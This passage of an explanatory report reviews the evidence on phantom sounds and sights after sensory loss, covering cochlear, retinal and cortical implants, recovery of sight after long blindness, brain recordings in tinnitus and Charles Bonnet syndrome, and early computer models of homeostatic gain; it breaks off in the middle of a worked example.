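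In *Tinnitus Suppression by Intracochlear Electrical Stimulation in Single Sided Deafness*, Arts, George and colleagues (2016) report that one of their ten patients struggled to adjust to the new sound. They attribute this partly to her circumstances, as she was looking after two young children in a noisy home and her mother died during the trial. *Tinnitus reduction in patients with single-sided deafness* (Wendrich, Assouly and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger Dutch trial in which 3 of 28 people with implants stopped using them or dropped out within two years. Two of the three had the implant removed because of unexplained pain. The paper does not describe any of the three as leaving because of phantom sounds.

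### Retinal implants

In macular degeneration the photoreceptors die, but many of the retinal cells they signal to survive. A retinal implant stimulates these surviving cells. The PRIMA implant is a chip 2 millimetres wide with 378 pixels, which surgeons slide under the damaged patch of retina. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and a projector in the glasses sends a processed version to the chip in near-infrared light. Each pixel turns the light into electrical pulses that stimulate the retinal cells next to it. The rest of the retina and the optic nerve then carry the signal to the brain. The first five users saw white or yellow patterns where they had seen nothing, according to *Brain–Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review.

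The main trial, described in *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025), included 38 people with an average age of 79 at 17 centres in five European countries. Of the 32 tested after a year, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before surgery. At six months, only 20 of 35 had improved that much, which suggests that users need time and practice. Much of the gain came from the glasses' zoom, which participants could set to as much as 12 times. Without it, their sharpness of vision averaged about 20/417, meaning they could read from 20 feet what a normal eye can read from 417.

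Twenty-seven of the 32 read letters, numbers or words with the implant at home, and 22 reported medium to high satisfaction. But a questionnaire on how poor sight affected their lives showed no clear change. Holz and colleagues suggest the questionnaire may not be sensitive enough for people who see so little. One participant withdrew, three died and two were unavailable for testing. There were 26 serious adverse events, such as raised pressure in the eye, all related to the surgery, alone or in combination with the device. The trial had no control group, and the company behind the implant helped fund it and analysed the data.

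The trial's planned outcomes did not include hallucinations. Many people with macular degeneration have Charles Bonnet syndrome, so a trial like this could show whether artificial input in the blind patch eases or worsens their hallucinations.

How well an implant's signal fits the visual system depends partly on where the implant connects. PRIMA stimulates cells early in the retina, which preserves some of the normal processing. Holz and colleagues contrast it with an older device, Argus II, which also activated nerve fibres passing by from other parts of the retina, so users saw a distorted map of the scene. A chip from 2010 used 1,500 light sensors that received the image through the eye's own lens. *Subretinal electronic chips allow blind patients to read letters* reports that one man who had been blind for several years could use it, without a training period, to approach people in a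 room and read large letters as whole words. He did best of the three patients, so his results do not show how well a typical patient would do.

### Visual-cortex implants

If the optic nerve is dead, an implant has to stimulate the brain directly. When an electrode passes current into the visual cortex, the person sees a phosphene, a spot of light that no external light causes. By this report's definitions, a phosphene is a hallucination, but a camera could in principle make phosphenes useful by linking each one to something real.

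The best-described case is a 57-year-old woman who had been totally blind for 16 years. Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues implanted 96 electrodes near the back of her brain for six months, and 88 of them reliably made her see spots of light, called phosphenes (*Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array*, 2021). Most were white and looked like pinpoints at arm's length. A stronger current made a spot brighter but not clearly larger. When the team stimulated two electrodes at once, she saw two separate spots in only 23.6 per cent of trials, and otherwise a single larger one. After training she could recognise only five letters (I, L, C, V and O), according to *Clinical Progress and Optimization of Information Processing in Artificial Visual Prostheses*.

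She also saw spontaneous phosphenes. She had seen some before the operation, as many blind people do, but they became more frequent afterwards. She saw one every 5 to 10 seconds in the first days and one every 30 to 60 seconds by six weeks, and they were rare after 12 weeks. The electrodes recorded no matching rise in firing, and brain-wave recordings showed no sign of epilepsy. Fernández and colleagues do not identify the cause. It may have been the surgery or the stimulation, so the case does not show that badly matched input alone produces phantoms.

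At first she found it very hard to tell the unwanted spots from the evoked ones. She learned with the help of a tone, which sounded whenever the team stimulated an electrode, and the location of the evoked spots, which always appeared in the same part of her visual field. The researchers then tested her with 1,000 real stimuli and 500 fake ones, all accompanied by the tone. She reported a phosphene for 947 of the real stimuli and 23 of the fake ones. So a person can learn to tell phantoms from real input, at least when the input is regular and marked by a cue.

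In 2025 the same Spanish group reported on two blind people whose implant also records how nerve cells respond and adapts the next pulses in real time. With it they recognised patterns, movements, shapes and some letters, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Electrodes capable of evoking vision and adapting in real time* (2025). Origo's *Új remény a vakoknak* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a 27-year-old man who lost his sight through a brain injury. When stimulated, he saw flashes, dots and shapes that sometimes resembled stars or fireworks. The same pulse did not always have the same effect, and the activity recorded in his brain predicted what he saw better than the electrode settings did.

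Early implants lay on the surface of the brain and could cause worse problems than stray lights. *Advances in implantable bionic devices for blindness* mentions system failures, infections and seizures with a 1970s design. The electrodes now used in Spain go into the cortex and need much less current.

In the Spanish trial, researchers at first mistook one participant's real sight for phantom percepts. *The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 65-year-old man who had been blind for more than three years after both optic nerves lost their blood supply. Two days after the operation, he said he could see lights and movement in front of him. Extra phosphenes can follow implantation, so the researchers explained these to him and tried to reassure him. When he insisted, one of them moved their arms about, and he described the position correctly every time. He could eventually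 read large characters, and 18 months after surgeons removed the implant, his sight with both eyes was still 11 times better than at the start, though well within the range of blindness. The other three participants had no such recovery.

### Sight restored after long blindness

Surgery that clears a cloudy eye gives the brain signals from a real retina, but those signals are unfamiliar to someone blind since infancy. The most famous patient is Sidney Bradford, an Englishman who lost his sight at about ten months old and had two corneal grafts at 52. *Recovery from Early Blindness* (Gregory and Wallace, 1963) reports that when the bandages came off, he heard the surgeon's voice, turned towards it and saw a blur that he realised must be a face.

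He could soon read capital letters, which he had learned by touch at a school for the blind, and tell the time from a wall clock, as he had long done by feeling the hands of his watch. He could not read lower-case letters, which he had never been taught by touch. He also misjudged heights, and thought he could lower himself by his hands from a hospital window that was 10 metres or more above the ground. In a museum he could not make sense of a lathe until he had run his hands over it with his eyes shut. Then he opened his eyes and said that now he had felt it, he could see it.

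His mood got worse. As a blind man he had been cheerful and active, and had crossed busy roads alone, but traffic terrified him once he could see it. He found the world drab, disliked flaking paint and other blemishes, and often sat in the dark in the evenings. He died less than two years after the operations. Gregory and Wallace thought that depression was common among people who recover sight after many years, but it's hard to separate the effect of strange input from the loss of his old life as an unusually capable blind man.

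Mike May, an American who lost his sight at three and regained it in one eye at 46, adapted better but also found some of what he saw frightening. He was an expert blind skier, but when he first skied with his eyes open he felt he was about to crash. *Long-term deprivation affects visual perception and cortex* (Fine, Wade and colleagues, 2003) reports that he was good at seeing movement but still struggled with faces and three-dimensional shapes two years after surgery.

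Project Prakash finds and treats blind children in India and studies how they learn to see. In *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt* (2011), Held, Ostrovsky and colleagues tested five patients aged 8 to 17 soon after surgery. The patients could match one seen shape to another in 92 per cent of trials, but when they felt a shape and then tried to pick it out by sight, they succeeded in only 58 per cent, close to chance. Those who took the test again did much better, in some cases after only days. In *Visual Parsing After Recovery From Blindness* (2009), Ostrovsky, Meyers and colleagues found that newly sighted people broke pictures into too many pieces, seeing each patch of colour or overlap as a separate object. They saw an object as one thing when its parts moved together, and over months they learned to do the same with still pictures.

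These patients were confused by what they saw, but their difficulties were mostly illusions or failures of recognition. Accounts of the children's mood are more encouraging than Bradford's story. Kalia, Gandhi and colleagues (2017) surveyed children treated by the project and reported improvements in their quality of life. Children have had less time to build a life around blindness, so they have less to lose, and their families had often hoped for the operation.

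### Goggles that invert or shift the view

Goggles let researchers create a mismatch in people with normal sight and then remove it. In 1897 the American psychologist George Stratton described wearing lenses that turned the view upside down and swapped left and right. He wore them for 87 hours over eight days and kept his eyes covered the rest of the time. At first he reached in the wrong direction, and the scene swam whenever he moved his head. After a few days the swimming faded and he could move around the house without much thought. At times the world seemed the right way up, mainly when he was active and not thinking about it. When he took the lenses off, the room looked bewildering for several hours, though not upside down.

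Later researchers have disputed whether the view through inverting goggles ever turns upright. In *The Myth of Upright Vision*, Linden, Kallenbach and colleagues (1999) had four people wear such goggles for six to ten days. All four quickly learned to act correctly, but none came to see the world as upright. So people can learn to use a mismatched signal well even though it still looks wrong to them.

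People adapt to smaller distortions much faster. A person who looks through prisms that shift the view to one side misses when pointing at a target, but usually corrects the error within a few dozen attempts. When the prisms come off, the person misses in the other direction for a while. This after-effect shows that the brain has changed how it links sight to movement, because someone who was only compensating deliberately could stop.

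### Tinnitus relief from cochlear implants

If lost input causes phantom sounds, restoring some of it should relieve them, even if the restored signal differs from normal input. The best test is the Dutch trial by Wendrich and colleagues, which included 120 people who were deaf in one ear. It randomly assigned 29 of them to a cochlear implant. The others tried two simpler devices and then chose one or neither. These were a bone conduction device, which sends sound through the skull, and a hearing aid that picks up sound on the deaf side and plays it to the good ear. Neither is designed to stimulate the deaf ear's nerve.

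The table gives median scores on a tinnitus handicap questionnaire and a tinnitus burden rating (both 0 to 100), and the number of people who had no tinnitus.

| Group | Handicap, start | Handicap, 24 months | Burden, start | Burden, 24 months | No tinnitus, start | No tinnitus, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | 27 | 4 | 70 | 10 | 2 of 28 | 7 of 24 |
| Bone conduction device | 21 | 12 | 70 | 45 | 3 of 25 | 2 of 19 |
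| Hearing aid for the good ear | 22 | 16 | 50 | 50 | 1 of 34 | 1 of 28 |
| No treatment | 26 | 29 | 51 | 70 | 2 of 26 | 3 of 21 |

The implant's benefit was present at three months and lasted two years. The handicap score fell by 23 points, and a fall of 7 is enough to matter to patients. Nobody in the implant group developed new tinnitus. Wendrich and colleagues count all seven people without tinnitus as completely resolved cases, but two people in the group had none to begin with, so only five may have been cured. On the other hand, anyone who reported no tinnitus skipped the questionnaires, so the median of 4 leaves out the people who did best.

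All participants knew which treatment they had, and Wendrich and colleagues think that most had joined in the hope of an implant, which Dutch insurance did not cover for them. Hope could have improved the ratings of the implanted group, and disappointment could have worsened those of the untreated group. These effects are less likely to explain a benefit that stayed the same for two years. Patients also rated their burden as 30 when the implant was off, compared with 10 when it was on and 70 before surgery. They gave the "off" rating at home from experience, so it may not be accurate.

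Arts and colleagues tested whether an implant has to encode surrounding sounds to relieve tinnitus. Their ten patients, who were deaf in one ear and had moderate to severe tinnitus, used two programs for three months each in random order. One encoded surrounding sounds as usual, and the other repeated a fixed pattern of pulses unrelated to them. After three months, the average tinnitus rating on a scale of 0 to 10 was 3.8 with the ordinary program and 4.5 with the fixed pattern, a difference that could easily be chance. With only ten patients, the trial could have missed a real advantage for the ordinary program. A week of fake stimulation, too weak to hear, had no significant effect on tinnitus.

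The patients heard the repeated pattern as a sound, but they found it more comfortable than their tinnitus, and it often faded from hearing as they got used to it. Relief lasted more than half an hour after switch-off in 47 per cent of the measurements, but in earlier tests on the same patients the tinnitus was back to its original loudness after a week without the implant. *Short- and Long-Term Effect of Cochlear Implantation on Disabling Tinnitus*, a review of 31 studies, found that complete relief lasted at most 24 hours after switch-off. It also found benefits up to 72 months after surgery in people who kept using their implants. The implant therefore seems to suppress the tinnitus without removing its cause.

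Results vary widely outside the Dutch trial. Song, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Tinnitus outcomes after cochlear implantation in single-sided deafness*, cite earlier studies in which 66 to 92 per cent of patients had significant relief. Alzahrani and colleagues describe a study of people with severe hearing loss in which 35 of 87 recovered from tinnitus after an implant in one ear. Ramakers and colleagues (2015) reviewed studies of people deaf in both ears and found that, in some, tinnitus got worse after implantation in as many as a quarter of those who already had it and developed in up to a tenth of those who did not.

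No comparable trial exists for visual phantoms. The blind woman's stray phosphenes became rare during months of stimulation, but they had become more frequent after the operation, so the decline may have been due to her recovery from surgery.

### When mismatched input becomes useful

Earlier experience with the sense makes the biggest difference. An American trial of a wireless cortical implant has now reached its third patient, and its doctors are looking for people who lost their sight as adults and saw normally for at least their first ten years, according to Newsbeast's *Εμφύτευμα εγκεφάλου για τεχνητή όραση τοποθετήθηκε σε τρίτο τυφλό ασθενή στις ΗΠΑ*. Bradford could read by sight only the letters he already knew by touch, which suggests that experience with another sense can partly make up for missing visual experience. An emulation of an adult who could see and hear would start with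 the earlier experience that Bradford lacked.

The distortion also has to stay the same for people to adapt to it. A cochlear implant assigns each frequency band to the same electrode every day, so users can learn the mapping. *Plasticity in Human Sensorimotor Control* (Held and Freedman, 1963) reports that people who looked through prisms whose strength kept changing did not adapt, and their pointing became less precise. A cortical implant is therefore harder to learn than a cochlear one if the same pulse produces a spot of light on one occasion and nothing on the next.

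Moving around helps people learn where things are. Held and Hein (1963) raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day in a striped drum, where one kitten walked and pulled the other around in a small gondola. Both saw much the same things, but only the kittens that walked learned to put out their paws for an approaching surface and to avoid a drop. The kittens that had ridden caught up after about two days of running free in a lit room. Held also found that people adapted to prisms when they moved their own arm but not when a machine moved it. Later researchers got some adaptation without active movement by showing people their errors. People can also learn to understand distorted speech without moving if they find out what the speaker said. Rosen's listeners needed someone to tell them when they had misheard the shifted sounds.

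How long adaptation takes depends on how much has to change. It takes minutes for a prism, days for inverting goggles and months for an implant. Some effects may never go away, such as the upside-down look of the world through goggles or May's trouble with faces. In these cases, people felt fear and low mood mostly because they could not yet make sense of what they perceived, or had given up hope of doing so, and not because their brains had invented images or sounds.

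## Recordings from brains deprived of input

If the brain becomes more sensitive when its input fails, cells in the deprived areas should fire more than usual, either by themselves or in response to the remaining signal. Recordings from animals with damaged hearing show this increase. The evidence from people is weaker. Several small studies have recorded a change in the visual cortex shortly before people with Charles Bonnet syndrome report a hallucination. But when researchers compare people who have phantom percepts with equally impaired people who don't, the differences are mostly small or inconsistent, and some studies find none.

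### Animals with damaged hearing

*Central Gain Control in Tinnitus and Hyperacusis* describes early experiments in which researchers exposed animals to loud noise. Afterwards, the auditory nerve responded only to much louder sounds than before, but the animals' hearing, judged by their behaviour, had worsened much less. The brain seemed to be making up for part of the loss. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an animal can combine signals from many fibres over time and an electrode on the nerve cannot. Later experiments bypassed the ear by passing current straight into hearing areas of the brain. In deafened animals, weaker currents caused a response, the responses were larger, and the animals noticed weaker currents than before.

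Recordings from several stages of the auditory pathway show the amplification in the inferior colliculus, but not in the auditory nerve or the cochlear nucleus, the first relay in the brainstem. In one experiment, chinchillas heard a 105-decibel tone for two hours. Afterwards the auditory nerve and cochlear nucleus responded much less to sound. The inferior colliculus, further up, needed a louder sound before it responded, but it responded to loud sounds more strongly than it had before the damage. Thirty days later its threshold had largely recovered, but its responses to loud sounds were still abnormally large.

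Single-cell recordings add detail that those broader measurements missed. Noise damage raised the responses of 23 per cent of cells in one part of the cochlear nucleus by about a quarter, and those of 70 per cent of cells in the inferior colliculus by 40 to 50 per cent. So the brain appears to amplify the signal at more than one stage.

The timing is harder to explain. In another experiment, an hour of very loud white noise weakened the responses of both the nerve and the inferior colliculus, but one hour after the noise ended, the auditory cortex was responding to loud sounds far more strongly than normal. The nerve never fully recovered, but the responses of the colliculus and cortex eventually settled at about their original size. That outcome fits homeostatic plasticity, but the early increase in the cortex seems too fast for it. About a third of the colliculus's direct fibres to the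 thalamus are inhibitory, so weakening the colliculus could reduce the inhibition of the areas above it. The change might instead begin in the cortex and spread downwards.

Stronger responses to sound could explain hyperacusis, in which ordinary sounds seem unbearably loud, but a phantom sound needs activity when there is no sound. The review reports that spontaneous firing also rises in the colliculus, thalamus and cortex after hearing damage, while in the damaged nerve it stays the same or falls. This is good evidence that the extra activity starts in the brain and not in the ear. It also fits the observation that a quiet sound in a patient's good ear can often cover up tinnitus that seems to come from the bad one.

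These results show that deprived hearing areas become overactive, but not that this overactivity is what people with tinnitus hear. Testing that theory requires comparing animals with and without signs of tinnitus, since researchers can only infer the condition from an animal's behaviour. One study of guinea pigs made this comparison and found that certain cells in the cochlear nucleus responded more strongly in the animals that seemed to have developed tinnitus.

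### Scans that match what people see

Most of the human evidence on vision comes from functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen. Blood flow rises a few seconds after nerve cells become more active, so the scans show activity indirectly and with a delay. They measure changes over time and do not give an absolute level of activity.

In 1998, ffytche and colleagues scanned people with Charles Bonnet syndrome while they hallucinated. *The Neural Mechanisms of Charles Bonnet Syndrome* (Tangtartharakul, Storrs and colleagues, 2026), a review article that has not yet been peer reviewed, reports that activity rose on the underside of the visual cortex before and during hallucinations. The location of the activity matched what people saw: those who saw colours had activity in an area that handles colour, and those who saw faces had it in an area that responds to faces and objects.

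Martinelli and colleagues (2020) studied people who had lost half of their visual field after a stroke. Visual hallucinations occurred only when the stroke had damaged the primary visual cortex and spared the more specialised areas beyond it. Those areas had lost their usual input but could still work, and they may have produced the hallucinations.

The match between what a person hallucinates and where the brain is active suggests that seeing a phantom face involves much the same machinery as seeing a real one. It does not show that deprivation made the face area overactive, because that area would also respond to a photograph of a face. To test the theory, researchers need to know what happens in the brain before the hallucination and whether it also happens in people who don't hallucinate.

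### The seconds before a hallucination

In *How do the blind 'see'?*, Hahamy, Wilf and colleagues (2020) studied five people aged 34 to 59 who had lost their sight as adults. Two saw flashes or shapes that changed too fast to report, so the main result comes from the other three. One saw a continuous stream of still pictures that changed about 124 times in an eight-minute scan. Another saw an unfamiliar man's face that appeared, disappeared and moved around. The third saw distorted black-and-white faces, rotating objects, patterns and flashes. All three kept their eyes closed in the scanner and either described what they saw or pressed a button.

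The team then made films from the descriptions and showed them to 13 sighted people, who reported what they saw in the same way. All participants, including 11 blind people who did not hallucinate, also imagined faces, houses, objects and patterns when told to.

Hallucinations activated areas throughout the visual system, in a pattern that weakly resembled the one in sighted people watching the films (median correlation 0.2). The timing differed more clearly. In the three patients' early visual areas, the signal began to rise an average of 2.33 scans before they reported a hallucination, compared with a lead of 0.26 scans in the sighted viewers. A scan is a single picture of the brain and usually takes one to three seconds. The early rise was largest in the early visual areas, smaller in more specialised ones, and absent when the patients imagined things on cue.

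Hahamy and colleagues conclude that random activity builds up in the early visual cortex until it crosses a threshold and sets off the rest of the visual system, as a real image would. The patients may instead have been slow to report what they saw, but the team argues that this would have shifted every visual area by about the same amount, whereas the lead in the face area was only one scan. The argument is reasonable, but the timing in the face area varied a lot between the three patients. The comparison with sighted viewers also fell just short of statistical significance when the team timed it from the viewers' own button presses.

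The scans also cannot show whether the build-up starts in the cortex or in the dying retina. All three patients had retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that kills the photoreceptors. Surviving ganglion cells can still produce noise, and the optic nerves may have been carrying it, even though two of the patients could not perceive light. It is therefore unclear whether an entirely silent nerve would lead to the same build-up.

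A newer study, *EEG changes associated with hallucinations caused by Charles Bonnet Syndrome* (Jolly, Assaf and colleagues, 2026), used scalp electrodes, which measure brain activity without the delay of a scan. It focused on alpha waves, a rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles a second at the back of the head that is usually weaker when the visual cortex is more excitable. The researchers recruited ten people who hallucinated often and got usable recordings from six, aged 37 to 94. Each pressed a button when a hallucination started and again when it stopped. They reported an average of 21 hallucinations in a session of about an hour, with a median length of about 40 seconds.

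Alpha waves were weaker in the half second before people reported a hallucination than in the second and a half afterwards. They didn't clearly change when hallucinations ended, so pressing a button doesn't explain the result. Electrodes over the front of the head and over a movement area showed no change either. Alpha waves were also weaker during the about eight seconds before the report than during the hallucination itself.

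Seeing something real also weakens alpha waves, so the drop might be an effect of a hallucination that had already begun. In that case the waves should have stayed weak while the hallucination lasted, but they did not. Still, Jolly and colleagues leave open whether the drop causes hallucinations or only accompanies them. The study had only six participants and no comparison group without hallucinations, so it can't show whether the same dips in alpha occur without hallucinations in other people with poor sight.

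### People with equal sight loss

A fair test of overactivity compares people who hallucinate with people who have similar eye disease and don't. In a 2018 experiment, Painter and colleagues did this with flickering images. An image that flickers at a fixed rate produces a wave at the same rate in the visual cortex, which researchers can separate from other brain activity. People with macular degeneration who hallucinated had larger waves in response to flicker at the edge of their vision than non-hallucinating patients or people with healthy sight. The extra response came mainly from an early visual area next to the primary visual cortex. The patients were not hallucinating at the time, so the difference seems to persist between hallucinations.

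Painter's result concerns responses to real input, while Hahamy's patients hallucinated with their eyes shut. Both kinds of overactivity could exist, and some patients may need a remaining signal to trigger their hallucinations. Tangtartharakul and colleagues describe a patient who suddenly became nearly blind in one eye and whose hallucinations stopped when a patch blocked the poor signal from that eye. Another patient, who had glaucoma, switched from eye drops that narrow the pupil to drops that do not. This improved the visual signal, and the hallucinations eased. These are single cases, but they suggest that a poor signal can be worse than none, at least when the other eye works.

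The largest comparison of this kind, *Visual cortical activity in Charles Bonnet syndrome* (daSilva Morgan, Collerton and colleagues, 2025), included 19 people with the syndrome and 18 with eye disease who had never hallucinated. The groups were similar in age, averaging 79, and in sharpness of vision. Most people in both groups had macular degeneration.

The most direct test used a coil against the back of the head to send brief magnetic pulses into the visual cortex. A strong enough pulse makes the person see a phosphene. The researchers looked for the weakest pulse that caused one, assuming that a more excitable cortex would respond to a weaker pulse. They tested 14 of the people with the syndrome and had usable results from 15 of the others. The median threshold was 73 per cent of the machine's maximum in people who hallucinated and 78 per cent in those who did not, a difference that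 could easily be due to chance. Thresholds varied more among the people who hallucinated.

Within the group that hallucinated, however, people with lower thresholds had more severe hallucinations (a strong correlation of −0.62) and found them more irritating. Thresholds had no clear link with how often the hallucinations came, how long they lasted or how distressing they were. The researchers compared thresholds with about eight ratings in only 14 people, so some of the links may be due to chance. If the link with severity is real, excitability may affect how severe hallucinations are but not who has them. The lack of a clear link with distress is consistent with the tinnitus surveys, in which loudness was a poor predictor of suffering.

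The table shows median values for people with no hallucinations, mostly simple hallucinations, and mostly complex hallucinations. Theta waves are slower than alpha waves, and a large share of theta waves suggests that the cortex is working less normally. Opening the eyes usually weakens alpha waves, and the last row gives this drop as a fraction.

| Measure | No hallucinations | Mostly simple | Mostly complex |
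|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic pulse needed for a phosphene (% of maximum) | 78 | 82 | 56.5 |
| Alpha share of brain waves, eyes closed | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Theta share of brain waves | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Drop in alpha when the eyes open | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

People with mostly simple hallucinations look much like people with none. The differences come from the group with complex hallucinations, whose alpha waves hardly changed when they opened or shut their eyes. This group also had a lower threshold for phosphenes, but that could be due to chance. DaSilva Morgan and colleagues suggest that the visual cortex of these patients is always active, so it does not settle when the eyes close. That is hard to reconcile with the 13 German patients who hallucinated only with their eyes open.

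Other differences between the groups could also explain part of the result. The people with complex hallucinations were on average eight years older than those with simple ones, and brain waves tend to slow with age. They also seemed to have poorer contrast vision, though neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers measured sight with both eyes open, so people who hallucinated may have had a much worse second eye that the test missed. The people who hallucinated did report managing less well with everyday tasks.

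During scans, the same participants moved their eyes back and forth across a checkerboard and then rested in front of a grey screen. The early visual areas of people who hallucinated responded less to the checkerboard than the comparison group's did, which at first seems to contradict the theory. In 1998, ffytche's team had found something similar. Both teams suggest that the cortex was already active during rest, which left less room for an increase. This may be right, since MRI only measures the difference between the two conditions. But this explanation lets supporters of the theory count both a larger response, like Painter's, and a smaller one as evidence for it. Measuring activity at rest directly would be a better test.

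### Brain chemistry

Nerve cells inhibit one another mainly with a chemical called GABA and excite one another mainly with glutamate. A deprived cortex might become overactive because it has less GABA. Bridge, Wyllie and colleagues tested this in *Neurochemistry and functional connectivity in the brain* (2024) using magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which estimates the amount of a chemical in a block of brain tissue. They compared six people with Charles Bonnet syndrome to six with similar sight loss but no hallucinations.

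The two groups did not differ significantly in either chemical. GABA levels in the early visual cortex were nearly identical. In an area that responds to objects, the people who hallucinated had about 12 per cent less GABA, which is the direction the theory predicts, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance. Their glutamate in that area was, if anything, also lower, which the theory does not predict.

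With six people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference, about 1.8 times the normal spread between people. For GABA in the object area, that means a drop of nearly a fifth. A shortage that large is therefore unlikely, but the study provides little evidence about a smaller one. Each measurement also averaged more than eight minutes of activity in a block of tissue over 2 centimetres across, so it would have missed a brief or local change.

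Bridge and colleagues also scanned the participants as they looked at pictures of objects and at scrambled versions. The groups' responses did not differ under a strict analysis. In a looser analysis, whose results apply only to these 12 people, those who hallucinated responded more strongly to objects. This is the opposite of the weaker responses to a checkerboard that daSilva Morgan's team found. Connections between brain areas at rest were very similar in the two groups. An earlier comparison of the patients and controls from daSilva Morgan's study had found no differences in brain structure.

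Another chemical, acetylcholine, may matter. It helps control alertness and attention, and drugs that block it often cause visual hallucinations. A high ratio of theta to alpha waves is an indirect sign of low acetylcholine in some forms of dementia, and daSilva Morgan's patients with complex hallucinations had a high ratio. Case reports describe patients who improved on drugs that raise acetylcholine, and others who improved on gabapentin or pregabalin, which calm nerve cells. These reports are weak evidence because hallucinations come and go without treatment. Spectroscopy can't detect acetylcholine, so testing this idea in patients will take a different kind of scan.

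### Turning the visual cortex down

The comparisons so far can show only that excitability and hallucinations are correlated. In a trial published in 2022, daSilva Morgan's team tried to change excitability in 16 people from their comparison study, to see whether the hallucinations changed too. They passed a weak direct current through scalp electrodes, arranged so that it should make cells in the visual cortex less likely to fire. Each person received both real and fake stimulation at different times, so the team could compare each person's responses to the two.

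People hallucinated less often after the real stimulation. Those whose alpha waves had been weakest and least responsive beforehand were the most likely to benefit, as expected if an excitable cortex causes hallucinations and the current calms it. The current probably acted mostly on early visual areas, and may have reduced the signals they send to the areas that respond to faces or objects. This would fit Hahamy's finding that activity builds up in the early areas first.

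The trial is the best evidence that activity in the visual cortex helps cause these hallucinations, but it is weaker evidence of how. Bridge and colleagues report that the hallucinations became rarer without any change in the electrical measure of excitability, while Jolly and colleagues report that the trial did find changes in slower brain waves. These findings are compatible, but if the current worked by making the cortex less excitable, the measure of excitability should have changed. The measure may be too crude to detect the change, or the current may have helped in some other way. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because the trial had only 16 participants.

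### Whether gain explains tinnitus

The same problem arises in people with tinnitus. In the 2019 review *Tinnitus*, Sedley finds the evidence compelling that damage to the ear raises gain in the brain. But gain changes dramatically after such damage whether or not the person or animal develops tinnitus. Sedley therefore asks whether raised gain always leads to tinnitus, and whether tinnitus ever occurs without it.

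The Mainz survey suggests that raised gain is not sufficient for tinnitus, since many of the people there who had hearing loss without tinnitus presumably had raised gain. The theory's defenders could reply that gain has to pass a certain level, or rise in particular cells, before a person hears a phantom sound. The guinea pig study gives this reply some support. It is harder to test whether raised gain is necessary, since hearing damage that standard tests miss could also raise it.

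Most studies can't settle either question because of the groups they compare. If researchers compare people who have tinnitus and hearing loss with people who have neither, any difference might come from the hearing loss alone. They need a group with the same hearing loss but no tinnitus, or animals that had the same noise exposure but did not develop tinnitus. Sedley found that such groups were usually missing. A few studies did find differences specific to tinnitus in group averages, but the limited attempts to identify tinnitus in individuals from measures of gain had failed.

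A low phosphene threshold is a similarly poor indicator of who has Charles Bonnet syndrome. DaSilva Morgan and colleagues suggest that sight loss may make the cortex more excitable in everyone who loses sight, since even a short time in the dark lowers the threshold in sighted people. If so, raised gain could predispose everyone with sight loss to phantom percepts, and some other factor would determine who has them.

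Sedley lists candidates for that extra factor. The person may pay close attention to the activity, or the brain may fail to filter it out before it reaches awareness. The brain may also come to predict the sound, so that silence no longer counts as normal, or form a lasting memory of it. Several of these fit the generative account of perception better than the idea of a simple amplifier. They are also hard to test separately, because someone who notices a sound will probably attend to it, remember it and expect it. A scan of a person who has had tinnitus for years therefore cannot show which came first.

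### Scanning between hallucinations

Constant tinnitus is present during a recording, but visual hallucinations are usually brief and unpredictable, and most studies have measured the brain between them. In daSilva Morgan's study, only two people hallucinated constantly, and none of the others reported a hallucination during the tests. Bridge and colleagues think this could explain their own negative result, because they suggest that the visual cortex is normal most of the time and becomes overactive only briefly, around a hallucination.

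The recordings fit this suggestion fairly well. All three studies that recorded hallucinations as they happened (ffytche's, Hahamy's and Jolly's) found a change in visual areas at or before the reported start. The studies that compared groups outside episodes found larger responses to flicker, smaller responses to a checkerboard, no clear difference in thresholds and no difference in GABA.

But if the cortex really is normal between episodes, that is a problem for the theory of raised gain. Homeostatic plasticity is slow, so a cortex that had adapted to poor input should stay sensitive all day, and researchers should find the difference whenever they measure it. The theory could still be right if patients who don't hallucinate also have raised gain, or if the studies were too small to detect the difference. Where the numbers are clear, each study had between 6 and 19 people with the syndrome,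 and individual thresholds vary widely even among people with healthy sight.

Studying only people who hallucinate during a recording biases the sample toward those who hallucinate often. Jolly's participants had hallucinations many times an hour, whereas many patients have them only occasionally, for a few seconds. Frequent hallucinations may have a different cause from rare ones.

Two kinds of study would help more than another small comparison. One, which Hahamy and colleagues call for, would scan spontaneous activity in blind people who do and don't hallucinate. If the same slow build-ups were common in those who don't, the build-up could not be the whole cause. The other would follow people with eye disease for years to find out whether the cortex becomes more excitable before the first hallucination or only afterwards. DaSilva Morgan and colleagues suggest something like this, but it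 would have to run for a long time, because hallucinations in their patients had begun anywhere from immediately to 19 years after the loss of sight.

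## Computer models that hallucinate when input is cut

Patients differ in too many ways for recordings to show whether lost input alone can produce a phantom. In a computer model, researchers can remove the input, change one property of the simulated cells and observe the effect. In these models, a simple rule that keeps each cell's average activity steady can turn lost input into extra activity in silence or into formed pictures. Most of these phantoms appear only if the cells adjust after the loss. When the input falls to zero, a phantom also needs some other source of activity.

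Modellers say that a network hallucinates when its internal activity represents something missing from its input. None of these models can show whether such activity would come with an experience.

### Gain and tinnitus

Schaette and Kempter (2006), in *Development of tinnitus-related neuronal hyperactivity through homeostatic plasticity after hearing loss*, tried to explain a puzzling result from animal experiments. Damage to the cochlea reduces activity in the auditory nerve, but within days some cells in the cochlear nucleus, the next stage of the auditory pathway, fire more in silence than they did before the damage.

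The model starts with everyday sound, whose loudness varies around an average of 40 decibels. A group of auditory nerve fibres turns loudness into a firing rate, from 50 spikes a second in silence to 250 in very loud sound. A cell in the brainstem multiplies its input by an adjustable gain. If the cell's average rate over several days departs from its healthy level, the gain changes until the average returns, but the gain cannot rise above three times its normal value.

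A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can produce a phantom. Suppose that

output = gain × (spontaneous input + sound-driven input)

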